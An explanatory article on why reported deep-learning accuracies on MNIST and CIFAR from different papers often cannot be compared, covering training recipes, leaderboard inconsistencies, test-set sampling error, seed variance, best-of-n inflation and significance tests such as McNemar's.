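# Why deep-learning accuracy figures from different papers often cannot be compared: training setup, compute and reporting on MNIST and CIFAR

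## What a reported accuracy is and what produces it

Image classification means giving each picture one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9, or "cat", "ship" or "truck". For more than a decade the standard tool has been the deep neural network, which consists of layers of adjustable numbers (the weights) that a computer sets by working through labelled examples. Researchers who propose a new network or training method usually test it on a public collection of images and report the percentage of test images that it labelled correctly. They put one such percentage, the headline accuracy, in the abstract or the main table next to the percentages of older methods, and use the gap to argue for the new one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* that most published machine-learning papers justify a new technique mainly by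 its better performance on a few key benchmarks.

### The images and the score

MNIST was the most common dataset at NIPS 2017, one of the field's main conferences, and CIFAR-10 was the second most common. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they mixed two American collections, one from Census Bureau employees and a messier one from high-school students, and that no writer appears in both the training and test sets.

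CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST. It has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The official split, given in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, is 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and split but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images.

Accuracy is the fraction of test images that a model labels correctly, and the error rate is the fraction it labels incorrectly. Differences between two accuracies are measured in percentage points, and on a test set of 10,000 images, each image is worth 0.01 points. A rise from 95.0% to 95.5% is therefore 0.5 points, or 50 images. An author can also report this change as a 10% reduction in errors, because the error rate falls from 5.0% to 4.5%.

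Accuracy on the 10,000 test images is meant to estimate accuracy on all the images of the same kind that the network might meet. For this to work, Recht and colleagues write, the test set must be large and the classifier must not depend on it. They add that researchers now commonly break the second requirement, both by tuning a network against the test set within one paper and by building on earlier designs that did well on the same images. The usual safeguard is a validation set, a set of labelled images held out for making such choices, so that the test set is used only for the final score. Neither MNIST nor CIFAR comes with one, so researchers who want one must take it from the training images.

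### A training run from start to finish

*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (Erkek, Balci and Halay, 2026) plainly describes one small CIFAR-10 run. The network has six convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Its main reported accuracy is 74.77%, far below the 99% of the best systems, but the run goes through the same stages as a large one.

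A reported accuracy depends first on how the data were split and prepared. Erkek and colleagues divided every pixel value by 255 and set aside 5,000 training images for validation, which left 45,000 for training. Other researchers tune on such a split and then retrain on all 50,000 images for the final score. If a paper omits this detail, readers can't tell which of the two training sets produced the result. LeCun and colleagues found that some methods make fewer errors on MNIST when the digits are centred by their bounding box instead of their centre of mass, and they ask anyone who does this to report it.

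Then the computer fills the network with random initial weights. A seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines these weights, the order of the images and any other random choices in the run. Changing only the seed changes the final accuracy slightly. Erkek and colleagues advise others to store the seed and the rule for drawing the initial weights, but their table of settings includes neither.

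During training, the network processes images in small groups called batches. With batches of 128, the 45,000 images make 351 full batches, with 72 images left over. Some programs use the remainder as a short batch and others drop it, and papers rarely report which. One pass over the training images is an epoch, and the epoch budget is the number of passes a run may take. The ten epochs used here come to about 3,500 weight updates.

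For each batch, the computer measures a loss, a number that grows when the network gives low probability to the correct labels. It then computes the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise if each weight rose. Papers usually name the loss, but they may omit additions to it, such as a penalty on large weights. Results can also vary because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and round as they go. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (Afzaal, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the causes of non-determinism, the differences between runs that remain when the code and the seed are the same.

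The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. Write θ for the weights, g for the gradient from the current batch and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The three most common rules are then:

- SGD (stochastic gradient descent): θ ← θ − ηg
- SGD with momentum: u ← μu + g, then θ ← θ − ηu
- Adam: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², then θ ← θ − ηm̂/(√v̂ + ε)

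Momentum keeps a running sum u of past gradients, so steps grow when successive gradients point in a consistent direction. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, corrects both for having started at zero (the hats), and divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives each weight its own step size. The learning rate, μ, the two βs, ε and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses before training, unlike the weights, which training finds. The description in Erkek and colleagues' table, "Adam with a learning rate of 0.001", leaves β₁, β₂ and ε to the defaults of the reader's software. Even "momentum 0.9" is ambiguous, because some libraries put the learning rate inside the running sum u, and the two versions give different updates once the learning rate changes during training.

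The learning rate usually changes during training, and a schedule sets how it rises or falls. The schedule may cut the rate tenfold at fixed epochs or lower it along a smooth curve to zero. Erkek and colleagues kept the rate constant. The effect of a schedule depends on the number of epochs, since one designed to reach zero at epoch 200 never gets there if the run stops at epoch 100. Many different runs can therefore fit the description in a paper that reports only the starting rate and the number of epochs.

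Many runs also use augmentation, random changes to the training images such as mirroring or small shifts, so that the network is seldom trained on exactly the same image twice. In an early example on Krizhevsky's page, a convolutional network had an error rate of 18% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and 11% with it. Jasper Snoek then got 15% with the same architecture, still without augmentation, by running an automated search for better hyperparameters. A later paper could cite any of these three figures as the network's error.

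After training, someone has to choose a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at some point in the run, and this choice affects the reported accuracy. In Erkek and colleagues' log, validation accuracy peaked at 74.77% in the seventh epoch and fell to 73.60% by the tenth. Validation loss was lowest in the fifth epoch, when accuracy was 73.67%. Stopping at any of these epochs is defensible, and the abstract gives the highest of the three accuracies.

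Accuracy on 5,000 validation images can only change in steps of 0.02 points, but several entries in the same log, including 74.77%, do not fall on such a step. They could come from a set of 10,000 images, the size of the test set, or from averaging over batches of unequal size. The published settings do not show which. If the test set was used, the best epoch was chosen on the images meant for the final score.

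A training run normally ends with one pass over the test images. The reported accuracy may come from one run, the mean of several or the best of several, and a paper may not say which. Some authors also average the network's predictions over an image and its mirror image, which tends to raise accuracy a little without more training. All of these choices, from the split of the data to the last epoch, make up the training recipe. The reported accuracy depends on both the network and the recipe, but results tables generally name only the network.

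### How figures from different papers come to share a table

A new method needs a baseline, an existing method to compare it with. Researchers can train the baseline themselves, with the same recipe and care as their own method, or copy its accuracy from the paper that introduced it. Copying requires no training and avoids the accusation that they trained the baseline badly. Afzaal and colleagues write that researchers often compare against reported results without re-running them, but give no count. The copied accuracy depends on the original epochs, augmentation and seed, which the new table doesn't show.

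An early table of MNIST results, on LeCun and colleagues' page, gathers test errors from more than a dozen publications. Two of its rows describe the same method, K-nearest-neighbours with Euclidean distance and no preprocessing, which labels a digit by looking up the most similar training digits. One row gives 5.0% errors and the other 3.09%, a difference of 191 test digits. The method has no initial weights or optimiser, so neither can explain the gap. Something else must have differed, perhaps the number of neighbours or the way of encoding the pixels, but the table has no column for it. Only one row on the page, for a committee of seven networks, includes a margin of uncertainty.

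Careful papers mark which results come from their own experiments. In *Astroformer* (Dagli, 2023), which tests a new network on photographs of galaxies, a line across the main table separates these from the rest. The paper reports a gain of 4.62 percentage points, from 90.24% for an older network, EfficientNetV2, to 94.86% for Astroformer. Dagli describes the method as a new arrangement of layers together with a careful selection of augmentation and regularisation (measures against memorising the training images). The gain over the older figure therefore reflects both the network and the training recipe.

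Leaderboards go further and rank figures that nobody meant to compare. The best known was Papers With Code, a community site where each benchmark consisted of a task, a dataset and a metric, none of which fixes the epochs, the augmentation or the computing power. Meta retired the site in July 2025, according to *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page by CodeSOTA, a site that aims to replace it. The old tables survive in archives. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, explains that users submit papers to the revived site and AI then fills in details, including evaluation results.

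The archived CIFAR-10 table at Papers With Code 2 has more than 200 rows. Its top entry is ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches), at 99.5%. LaNet is twentieth at 99.03%. The "Extra Data" column is marked "Yes" for ViT-H/14 and "No" for LaNet. Another leaderboard, CodeSOTA's *CIFAR-10*, lists the extra data as JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. ViT-H/14 was trained on those images before CIFAR-10, and such pretraining generally raises accuracy. CodeSOTA lists the smaller ViT-L/16 at 99.42% after pretraining on JFT-300M and at 99.0% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a public collection of photographs.

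The "Extra Data" column is not reliable enough for readers to sort by it and compare like with like. Three versions of the RDNet network all have "IN-1K pretrained" in their names, meaning they were first trained on ImageNet's standard set of over a million photographs, yet two are marked "Yes" and one "No". Astroformer is marked "Yes" at 99.12%, but Dagli trained it from scratch and reports its results on small datasets as obtained without extra training data.

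The opposite mistake seems to affect the entries from *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021). "Without pre-training" means that the networks had no training before ImageNet. The paper reports results on other datasets under transfer learning, where a network trained on one dataset continues training on another, and the CIFAR-10 figures almost certainly belong there. Five of the paper's six rows are marked "No", including a vision transformer at 98.6%, and one, a ResNet-50 at 97.4%, is marked "Yes".

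The ranking has no column for some other differences. It includes a classifier that never trained on CIFAR-10 labels ("zero-shot", 88.5%) and an "ensemble of 7 models" (89.4%). ResNet-18, a standard network of modest size, appears at both 95.55% and 90.65%, and the lower figure is the one marked "Yes" for extra data. A few scores, such as 94.4367% and 96.378%, have too many decimals for one run on 10,000 images, so they must be averages over several runs. The scores with two decimals around them might be averages, single runs or the best of many runs.

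### Three questions about one result

Afzaal and colleagues review several competing definitions of reproducibility. The most useful for accuracy tables comes from Goodman and colleagues, who distinguish reproducibility of methods, results and inferences.

Methods reproducibility means that a second person using the same code, data, settings and seed gets 95.31% again. This requires complete information about the run, and software and hardware that behave the same way each time. It is the narrowest of the three senses of reproducibility. A comparison can be unfair even if every run in it is reproducible, because repeating the runs also repeats whatever made the comparison unfair.

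To test results reproducibility, an independent group writes its own code from the description, without using the original code, and checks whether the score comes out close. Recht and colleagues' list of CIFAR-10 models, built from published code from several sources, hints at how much scores may differ between implementations. Two implementations of Wide ResNet, a popular broad variant of the residual network, scored 95.9% and 95.0% on the standard test set. The names do not show whether the two networks had the same size, so the 0.9-point gap may come partly from the network and partly from the training recipe.

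Inferential reproducibility concerns whether a paper's conclusion holds, which for most papers is that method A beats method B. The conclusion can hold even when the scores change. When Recht and colleagues tested models on a new test set they had collected, every model lost several points, but the ranking hardly changed. The conclusion can also be wrong when every score is correct. Suppose a paper reports 95.5% for A after 200 epochs and compares it with 95.0% for B, copied from a paper that trained for 100. Both figures may be exactly reproducible, but B might beat A if it were also trained for 200 epochs.

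Chen and colleagues trained a residual network, ResNet-152, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet with and without sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an addition to the optimiser that looks for weights whose near neighbours also have a low loss. The residual network was more accurate without SAM, by 78.5% to 74.6%, but the transformer was more accurate with it, by 79.9% to 79.3%. SAM also needs a second gradient calculation for every update, so an epoch with it takes about twice as much computation. A table that combined the ResNet figure without SAM and the transformer figure with SAM would put the transformer 1.4 points ahead, while a table with the other two figures would put the ResNet 4.7 points ahead.

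## How large a gap chance alone can produce

Two papers could use identical training settings and still report different accuracies because their random seeds differed. A different sample of 10,000 test images would also have given a different score. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, names four sources of chance that a fair comparison must allow for: the selection of test images, the selection of training images, randomness in the training method, and wrong labels. The effect of the test images is the easiest to calculate.

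### The error in a single score

Suppose a trained network would label a fraction p of all images of a certain kind correctly. Each test image is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "correct" with probability p. If the tosses are independent, the number of correct labels on n images follows a binomial distribution, and the measured accuracy has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from p) of

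√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a network with a true accuracy of 95% and a test set of 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points. About 95% of such test sets would give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, or between 94.6% and 95.4%. At 99.5%, a typical accuracy on MNIST, the standard error is 0.07 points, or seven test images.

When two scores come from separate test sets, each has its own error, so the standard error of the gap between them is about √2 times that of a single score. For accuracies near 95%, that is 0.31 points. The gap must reach 1.96 × 0.31, or about 0.6 points, to be significant at the 95% level. Two equally good networks would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies, always with 10,000 test images.

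| True accuracy | Expected errors | Standard error of one score (points) | Gap that two independent scores need (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 500 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 98% | 200 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

A gain from 95.0% to 95.5% falls short of this threshold. In the archived Papers With Code ranking for CIFAR-10, the top entry and the twentieth are 0.47 points apart, so neighbours among these entries differ on average by two or three test images. Some gaps are too large for this kind of chance to explain. For example, the two implementations of Wide ResNet that scored 95.9% and 95.0% are about three standard errors apart.

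### Two methods on the same test images

Papers on MNIST and CIFAR nearly always use the same official test images, and different networks often misclassify the same ones, so their scores are not independent. Dietterich points out that the simple test for two proportions ignores this. In simulations, the test found a difference too often when two algorithms had the same overall error rate but made most of their errors on different kinds of example. With real algorithms, its usual fault was missing differences that existed.

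An image that both networks label correctly, or both label wrongly, gives no information about which is better. Only the disagreements count. Quinn McNemar introduced a test built on this idea in 1947, according to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018). Let b be the number of images that only network B gets wrong, and a the number that only network A gets wrong. If the networks are equally good, each disagreement is a fair coin toss, and

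z = (b − a) / √(b + a)

should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. A common variant squares z after subtracting 1 from the size of the difference, to correct for the fact that counts move in whole steps, and compares the result with 3.84.

Suppose network A makes 470 errors on the 10,000 images (95.3% accuracy), network B makes 500 (95.0%), and both get the same 285 images wrong. Then only B gets another 215 images wrong, and only A gets another 185 wrong. The gap is 30 images, or 0.3 points, and z is 30/√400 = 1.5. Two equally good networks would differ by at least this much about 13% of the time. The corrected version gives 29²/400 = 2.1, which is also below its threshold.

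The same 0.3-point gap could be strong evidence if the networks disagreed on fewer images. With only 100 disagreements, split 65 to 35, z would be 3. If the two networks made their errors independently, they would disagree on about 920 images and z would be 1.0, the same as in the simple two-proportion test. Accuracies of 95.3% and 95.0% in a table allow between 30 and 970 disagreements, so z could be anything from 1.0 to 5.5. To calculate z, the reader needs both networks' predictions for each image, which a copied accuracy figure does not include.

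A count of 400 disagreements is realistic for CIFAR-10. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, estimated how often each test image is misclassified across many runs of one training recipe with a mean accuracy of 94.42%. These estimates imply that two runs differing only in their seed will disagree on about 420 images. Networks A and B in the example could therefore differ only in their seed.

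A significance test can also fail to detect a real gain. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) relates the power of McNemar's test, its chance of detecting a difference that exists, to the size of the test set, the true gap and the share of examples on which the models have the same outcome. If the true gap is 0.3 points and the models' outcomes differ on 4% of images, a test on 10,000 images detects the gap only about one time in three. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 35,000 images. So when a paper's gain of 0.3 points fails the test, the test set is too small to tell whether the gain is real.

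McNemar's test compares two trained networks, whereas papers usually make claims about training methods. Dietterich warns that the test does not measure the effect of a different training set or seed, and recommends it only where those effects are small. Even so, it was the only one of the five tests with an acceptable rate of false alarms for algorithms that can be run only once. For methods that can be run ten times, Dietterich proposes splitting the data in half five times, training on each half in turn and testing on the other. This captures the effect of the training images, but each network learns from only half the data.

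### What a change of seed adds

The binomial formula describes one network on a fresh sample of images. A researcher who repeats a run with new seeds meets the reverse situation, in which the images stay the same and the network changes. If each run gets image i wrong with probability εᵢ, and errors on different images are independent of each other across runs, the accuracy varies between seeds with a variance of

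(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to this sum, so all the variation comes from images that some runs get right and others wrong. For Jordan's fully trained network, the formula predicts a standard deviation across seeds of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

At that accuracy, the binomial standard error is 0.23 points. Subtracting the seed variance from the total leaves a standard deviation of about 0.18 points, which comes from the particular 10,000 images in the test set. Averaging over more seeds can't reduce that part. Some of it cancels in a comparison of two methods on the same images, because hard images are hard for both.

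Jordan also proves that some variation between seeds is unavoidable if networks are class-wise calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the images that 30% of runs label "cat" really are cats. Trained networks roughly satisfy this condition. With two classes, the variance in accuracy between seeds is then about err/(2n), where err is the average error rate and n is the number of test images. With k classes, it is at least err/(nk). For ten classes, 5% error and 10,000 images, this gives a standard deviation of at least 0.07 percentage points.

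### The best of several runs

Researchers often train a network several times and report the best result. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, calculated how much this raises the reported score. If one run scores at most x with probability F(x), then n independent runs all score at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ, and the expected best score follows from that distribution. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 5 runs is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 is 1.539 above.

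With a seed standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 5 runs is expected to be 0.23 points above the mean, the best of 10 about 0.31 and the best of 20 about 0.37. A paper that reports its best run will therefore tend to show higher accuracy than a paper that reports the mean, even if both use the same method. The expected best keeps rising with more runs, so "the best accuracy of this network" has no definite meaning unless the paper gives the number of runs. Bajgar and colleagues note that papers usually omit this number, and they object that reporting the best run rewards whoever can pay for the most runs. Replication also cannot refute a reported best score, because even a hundred worse runs are compatible with one run having reached it.

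How much of the inflation reaches the published figure depends on which images the researcher used to pick the best run. If the choice rests on a validation set, the expected test accuracy of the chosen run is

μ + ρσ × 1.163 for five runs

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores and ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores. Choosing on the test images themselves makes ρ equal to 1, and the full 0.23 points go into the paper. Bajgar and colleagues found a correlation of almost zero in some of their own experiments, on reading-comprehension models. On CIFAR-10 Jordan found that a seed that was lucky on one half of the test images did no better than average on the other half. In such cases the best of ten runs on separate validation images is just an ordinary run, while the best of ten on the test images carries about 0.31 points that would vanish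 on new images.

Bajgar and colleagues still see a use for the best run, since someone who puts a network to use may well train several and keep the best. They propose reporting the expected best of n runs, estimated from a larger number m. The researcher ranks the m runs by validation score and takes a weighted average of their test scores, in which the run ranked j from the bottom has weight (j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ. With m = 10 and n = 5, the top run gets 41% of the weight, the next 26% and the third 16%. The resulting figures are comparable across papers only if the papers use the same n. *Show Your Work* (2019) extends the idea to tuning and reports the expected best validation score as a function of the number of trials.

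A leaderboard's top score is selected from hundreds of methods. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) show in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* that the top score on a test set overstates the best method's accuracy even when nobody has tuned on that set. The title refers to 1,000 programs that each guess 20 coin flips. The probability that at least one gets 18 or more right is 0.18. If 1,000 independent classifiers all have a true accuracy of 90%, their expected top score on 10,000 images is 90.96%. At a true accuracy of 95%, it is about 95.7%.

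This makes it hard for a better method to reach the top. With 3,000 test images and the same 1,000 classifiers, a newcomer with a true accuracy of about 91.1% has only a 10% chance of matching the expected top score of 91.73%. Real competitors resemble each other more than these simulated ones do, which reduces the effect. When Møllersen and Holsbø set the correlation from the measured similarity of ImageNet models, the expected overstatement fell from 1.73 to 1.40 points, and to 1.01 when the true accuracies also varied. The reduced overstatement is still large compared with the gaps near the top of most tables.

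### Chance in the whole pipeline

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treated everything between the dataset and the final accuracy as one random process. In their model, the available images are a random sample from a wider population, and a random split sets some aside for testing. Call the rest S. A search procedure, HOpt, tries out hyperparameters on S and returns the best it finds. A training procedure, Opt, then trains the network with those values:

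P(S) = Opt(S, HOpt(S))

Chance affects both training and the search for settings. Training depends on the initial weights, the image order, the augmentation and, in some networks, dropout, which switches off random units during training. The search depends on how it splits S into training and validation images and which settings it tries. A method's accuracy has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ over all these choices and over the split that sets the test images aside. A published headline accuracy is often a single draw from this distribution, but a claim that one method beats another is about the means.

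Bouthillier and colleagues then measured the components of this variation on five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images with VGG11, an older convolutional network; image segmentation (labelling every pixel) on the PascalVOC dataset; judging the sentiment of film reviews with the language model BERT; deciding, also with BERT, whether one sentence follows from another; and predicting which protein fragments bind to certain immune molecules. The measurements took the equivalent of about eight years on a single graphics processor.

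The study pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of keeping the official split. Each resampled dataset contained 4,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test images per class, drawn with replacement but with no image in more than one of the sets. The default recipe used a learning rate of 0.03 that decayed exponentially, momentum of 0.9, batches of 128, and random crops and mirroring. For each source of chance, the study changed the seed 200 times and kept all the others fixed. To measure the variation from tuning, it fixed the training seeds and ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each of three methods: random search, Bayesian optimisation (which uses past trials to choose the next), and grid search with slightly shifted grids.

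Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the images. The choice of hyperparameters, even after a search of 200 trials, contributed as much on average as the initial weights. These contributions overlap, so they do not add up to the total. Repeating a run with a few different initial weights, as is usual, therefore captures only a small part of the variation.

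The resampling changed both the training and the test images, so the experiment does not separate their effects. But on the three classification tasks, the binomial formula came close to the measured spread, which suggests that the limited size of the test sets explains most of it. Two papers that follow the official CIFAR-10 split use the same images, so this largest source of chance does not make their training runs differ. However, a gap on those 10,000 test images might not hold on others.

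Bouthillier and colleagues also used data from Papers With Code to compare σ with the improvements reported by successive record-setting papers, and found that the two were of the same order of magnitude. Some CIFAR-10 records exceeded the significance threshold and others did not, and the average improvement was about 2σ. The comparison somewhat understates the significance of the published records, because VGG11 is much less accurate than recent record holders and binomial error shrinks as accuracy rises. The record holders also shared a test set, which removes part of the noise from their comparison.

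Keeping the other sources of variation fixed was difficult. Results differed between GPU models and between PyTorch versions, and the team had to switch on special settings before convolutional networks would repeat exactly. They never got exact repeats on the segmentation task, where they trained 200 times with every seed fixed and reported the remaining spread as numerical noise.

### Why extra runs stop helping

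The best way to estimate μ is to repeat the whole pipeline k times, with a new hyperparameter search each time, and average the results. This average has variance σ²/k. If each search takes T trials, this requires about k × T trainings. Most researchers instead search once and train k times with the hyperparameters they found, which requires only k + T trainings. With k = 100 and T = 200, that is 300 trainings instead of 20,000.

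The cheaper method has a weakness, because all k runs share the same hyperparameters, which may happen to suit one split or one seed. The runs then tend to be too high or too low together. If V is the variance of one run and ρ the average correlation between runs, the variance of their mean is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.1, ten runs are equivalent to about five independent ones, a hundred runs to about nine, and no number of runs to more than ten.

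A researcher can lower ρ by letting more things vary from run to run, such as the data split, the image order and the augmentation as well as the initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this made the average more precise on most tasks. When only the initial weights varied, the average of up to 100 runs was no more precise than that of two repetitions of the full pipeline, even on the task where this worked best. When the data splits varied, 100 runs matched the precision of between two and ten repetitions. When everything except the hyperparameters varied, they matched between two and 100, depending on the task, and only the protein task reached the top of that range. A hundred repetitions of the full pipeline took 1,070 hours, while 100 runs with fixed hyperparameters took 21.

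### Deciding whether one method beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing two methods by P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B in a given run. To estimate it, they train both methods many times, pair the runs so that each pair shares a data split and as many seeds as possible, and count the share of pairs in which A scores higher. For equally good methods, the probability is 0.5. They propose 0.75 as the threshold for a difference that matters, which separated published improvements from noise reasonably well on the five tasks. If the two methods' scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 0.19 points between the means.

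To allow for chance in the count, the researcher resamples the observed pairs many times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. A counts as better if the lower end of this range is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. This rule is fairly lenient, since the estimate itself may be below 0.75. With 29 pairs, 20 wins are enough and 19 are not. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend at least 29 pairs, which keeps both false positives and false negatives at 5% when the true probability is 0.75. Their formula requires about 180 pairs if the true probability is 0.6, and more than 700 if it is below 0.55.

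They tested several decision rules on simulated methods whose variances came from the five tasks. One rule compares a single run of each method and picks A if it leads by at least about 2σ, the size of an average published improvement. It produced about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of real differences. Assuming normally distributed scores gives similar results. The gap between two single scores has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so A will lead an equally good B by 2σ or more about 8% of the time. If A has a 0.75 probability of beating B, its average lead is less than 1σ, so it will usually fall short of the threshold.

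Averaging 50 runs of each method while keeping the 2σ threshold cut false positives to below 5% but missed about 90% of real differences. Bouthillier and colleagues attribute the misses to the threshold, which does not shrink as the averages become more precise. The test based on P(A > B) had about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of real differences, even when the runs came from the estimator that uses less compute.

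The 10% figure for single runs assumes that readers require a lead of 2σ. Many tables print the highest accuracy in bold, however small the lead. If two equally good methods are each run once, the new one will appear in bold about half the time.

Bouthillier and colleagues say that their framework does not apply when the researcher is given a trained model and cannot control its training. An accuracy figure copied from another paper is harder to handle, because the researcher does not even have the model, has no pairs of runs to count, and often cannot learn how many runs the figure is based on. The framework can be used only if the researcher trains the older method again.

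### Where the calculations break down

The formulas for a single score all assume that errors on different test images are independent. In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) recommended at least 10,000 statistically independent handwritten characters when the expected error rate is about 1%, and suggested that 100 writers could supply 100 characters each. MNIST's test set has 10,000 images, but a network that misreads one of a writer's sevens may well misread the others. With 100 characters per writer, a correlation of only 0.01 between errors on the same writer's characters would nearly double the variance of the accuracy and raise its standard error by about 40%.

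The binomial explanation of seed variation also requires stable training. When Jordan trained networks for 4 epochs instead of 64, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56 because some of the networks really were better than others. The formula also failed on test images that differed markedly from the training images. Chance can therefore produce larger gaps than the formula suggests when training is very short or the test images are unusual.

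The binomial formula also doesn't account for choosing networks by their scores on the test images, a habit Recht and colleagues describe. A reported accuracy can therefore have a tiny standard error and still be too high for new images. Møllersen and Holsbø cite research suggesting that such overfitting has been slower than many feared, partly because the competing models are so similar and partly because the datasets have many classes.

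## Experiments that repeat the same training run

Theory predicts that two runs with different seeds will usually score a few tenths of a point apart. Several groups have checked this by training the same network many times and changing only the seed, the software or the machine.

### Ten thousand seeds for one network

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The title includes the command that sets the seed in PyTorch, a deep-learning library. Each run took 30 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), so all 10,000 took about 83 hours. The mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a difference of 1.82 points. Picard writes that vision researchers widely consider a gain of that size significant, and that it can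 help a paper get into a very selective conference.

The gap between the best and worst runs grows with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap is about 2.3 standard deviations (0.5 points here) for five runs and about 7.7 (1.77 points) for 10,000 runs, which is close to the gap Picard found. The standard deviation does not grow with the number of runs, so it is better for comparing studies.

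The 30-second runs might have stopped too early, so Picard also trained 500 networks for a minute each. These averaged 90.70%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points and a range from 90.14% to 91.41%. After epoch 25, mean accuracy stopped rising and the gap between the best and worst seeds did not narrow. Scores near 90.5% and near 91.0% were both common, and with this standard deviation, two runs that differ only in their seed will be at least 0.5 points apart about 8% of the time.

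Picard acknowledges that these networks are only about as accurate as good ones from 2016, and that better recipes may vary less. Better recipes do vary somewhat less, but the accuracy of fifty runs of a stronger recipe that Picard cites still ranged from 93.7% to 94.5%. The accuracy of Jordan's 64-epoch networks had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst of 60,000 seeds were 1.4 points apart.

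Few researchers would try 10,000 seeds on purpose, but Picard suspects that the field may do so by accident. The major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and each team tries many small changes before it submits. Even a change that makes no real difference produces a new random result, and reviewers tend to favour the highest scores. Picard's experiment does not measure how often this happens.

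### A hundred seeds for each of many networks

Picard's results come from one small network. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 runs in all. Twenty-eight of the experiments were on image classification, and the rest were on forecasting time series such as road traffic. On CIFAR, they trained three ResNets and two vision transformers for 200 epochs, with 45,000 training images and 5,000 for validation. They used deterministic software settings, so only the seed could change the result.

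| Network | CIFAR-10 mean (%) | Range (points) | Standard deviation (points) | CIFAR-100 mean (%) | Range (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.19 | 1.18 | 0.22 | 65.66 | 2.34 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-56 | 92.05 | 3.19 | 0.61 | 67.94 | 6.58 | 1.41 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.56 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 70.77 | 2.83 | 0.49 |
| ViT-S/8 | 78.16 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 49.94 | 1.92 | 0.36 |
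| ViT-B/8 | 78.64 | 2.04 | 0.32 | 48.92 | 2.02 | 0.45 |

The transformers' accuracies are low because they started from random weights, and transformers generally need far more images than CIFAR provides.

Most of the CIFAR-10 standard deviations are between 0.17 and 0.32 points, close to Picard's. Those on CIFAR-100 are larger, as expected from the binomial formula for a harder dataset. ResNet-56 is the exception on both datasets, with standard deviations of 0.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.41 on CIFAR-100. If errors on different images are independent from run to run, the standard deviation between seeds cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)/n), which for ResNet-56 is 0.27 and 0.47 points respectively. Some of the ResNet-56 runs must therefore have produced better networks than others. The ResNet-110 recipe began with a five-epoch warm-up because the network had trouble starting to converge. ResNet-56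 had no warm-up, which may have made it less stable.

When each of these networks is trained only once, the one with the lower average accuracy can score higher. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 beats ResNet-20 by 0.86 points on average, but given the spread between runs, ResNet-20 would score higher in about one such comparison in eleven. The smaller transformer would beat the larger one about one time in eight, although its mean is 0.48 points lower. Both estimates assume normally distributed scores.

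Coakley and Gundersen tested the assumption of normality with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how far a sample departs from a bell curve. Of the 28 image-classification experiments, 12 departed significantly from normal. They then tested whether most distributions were non-normal, and found no significant evidence of this for image classification (p = 0.83). The result for all experiments together was significant before correction for multiple tests, but not after. Only the forecasting models still showed a systematic departure.

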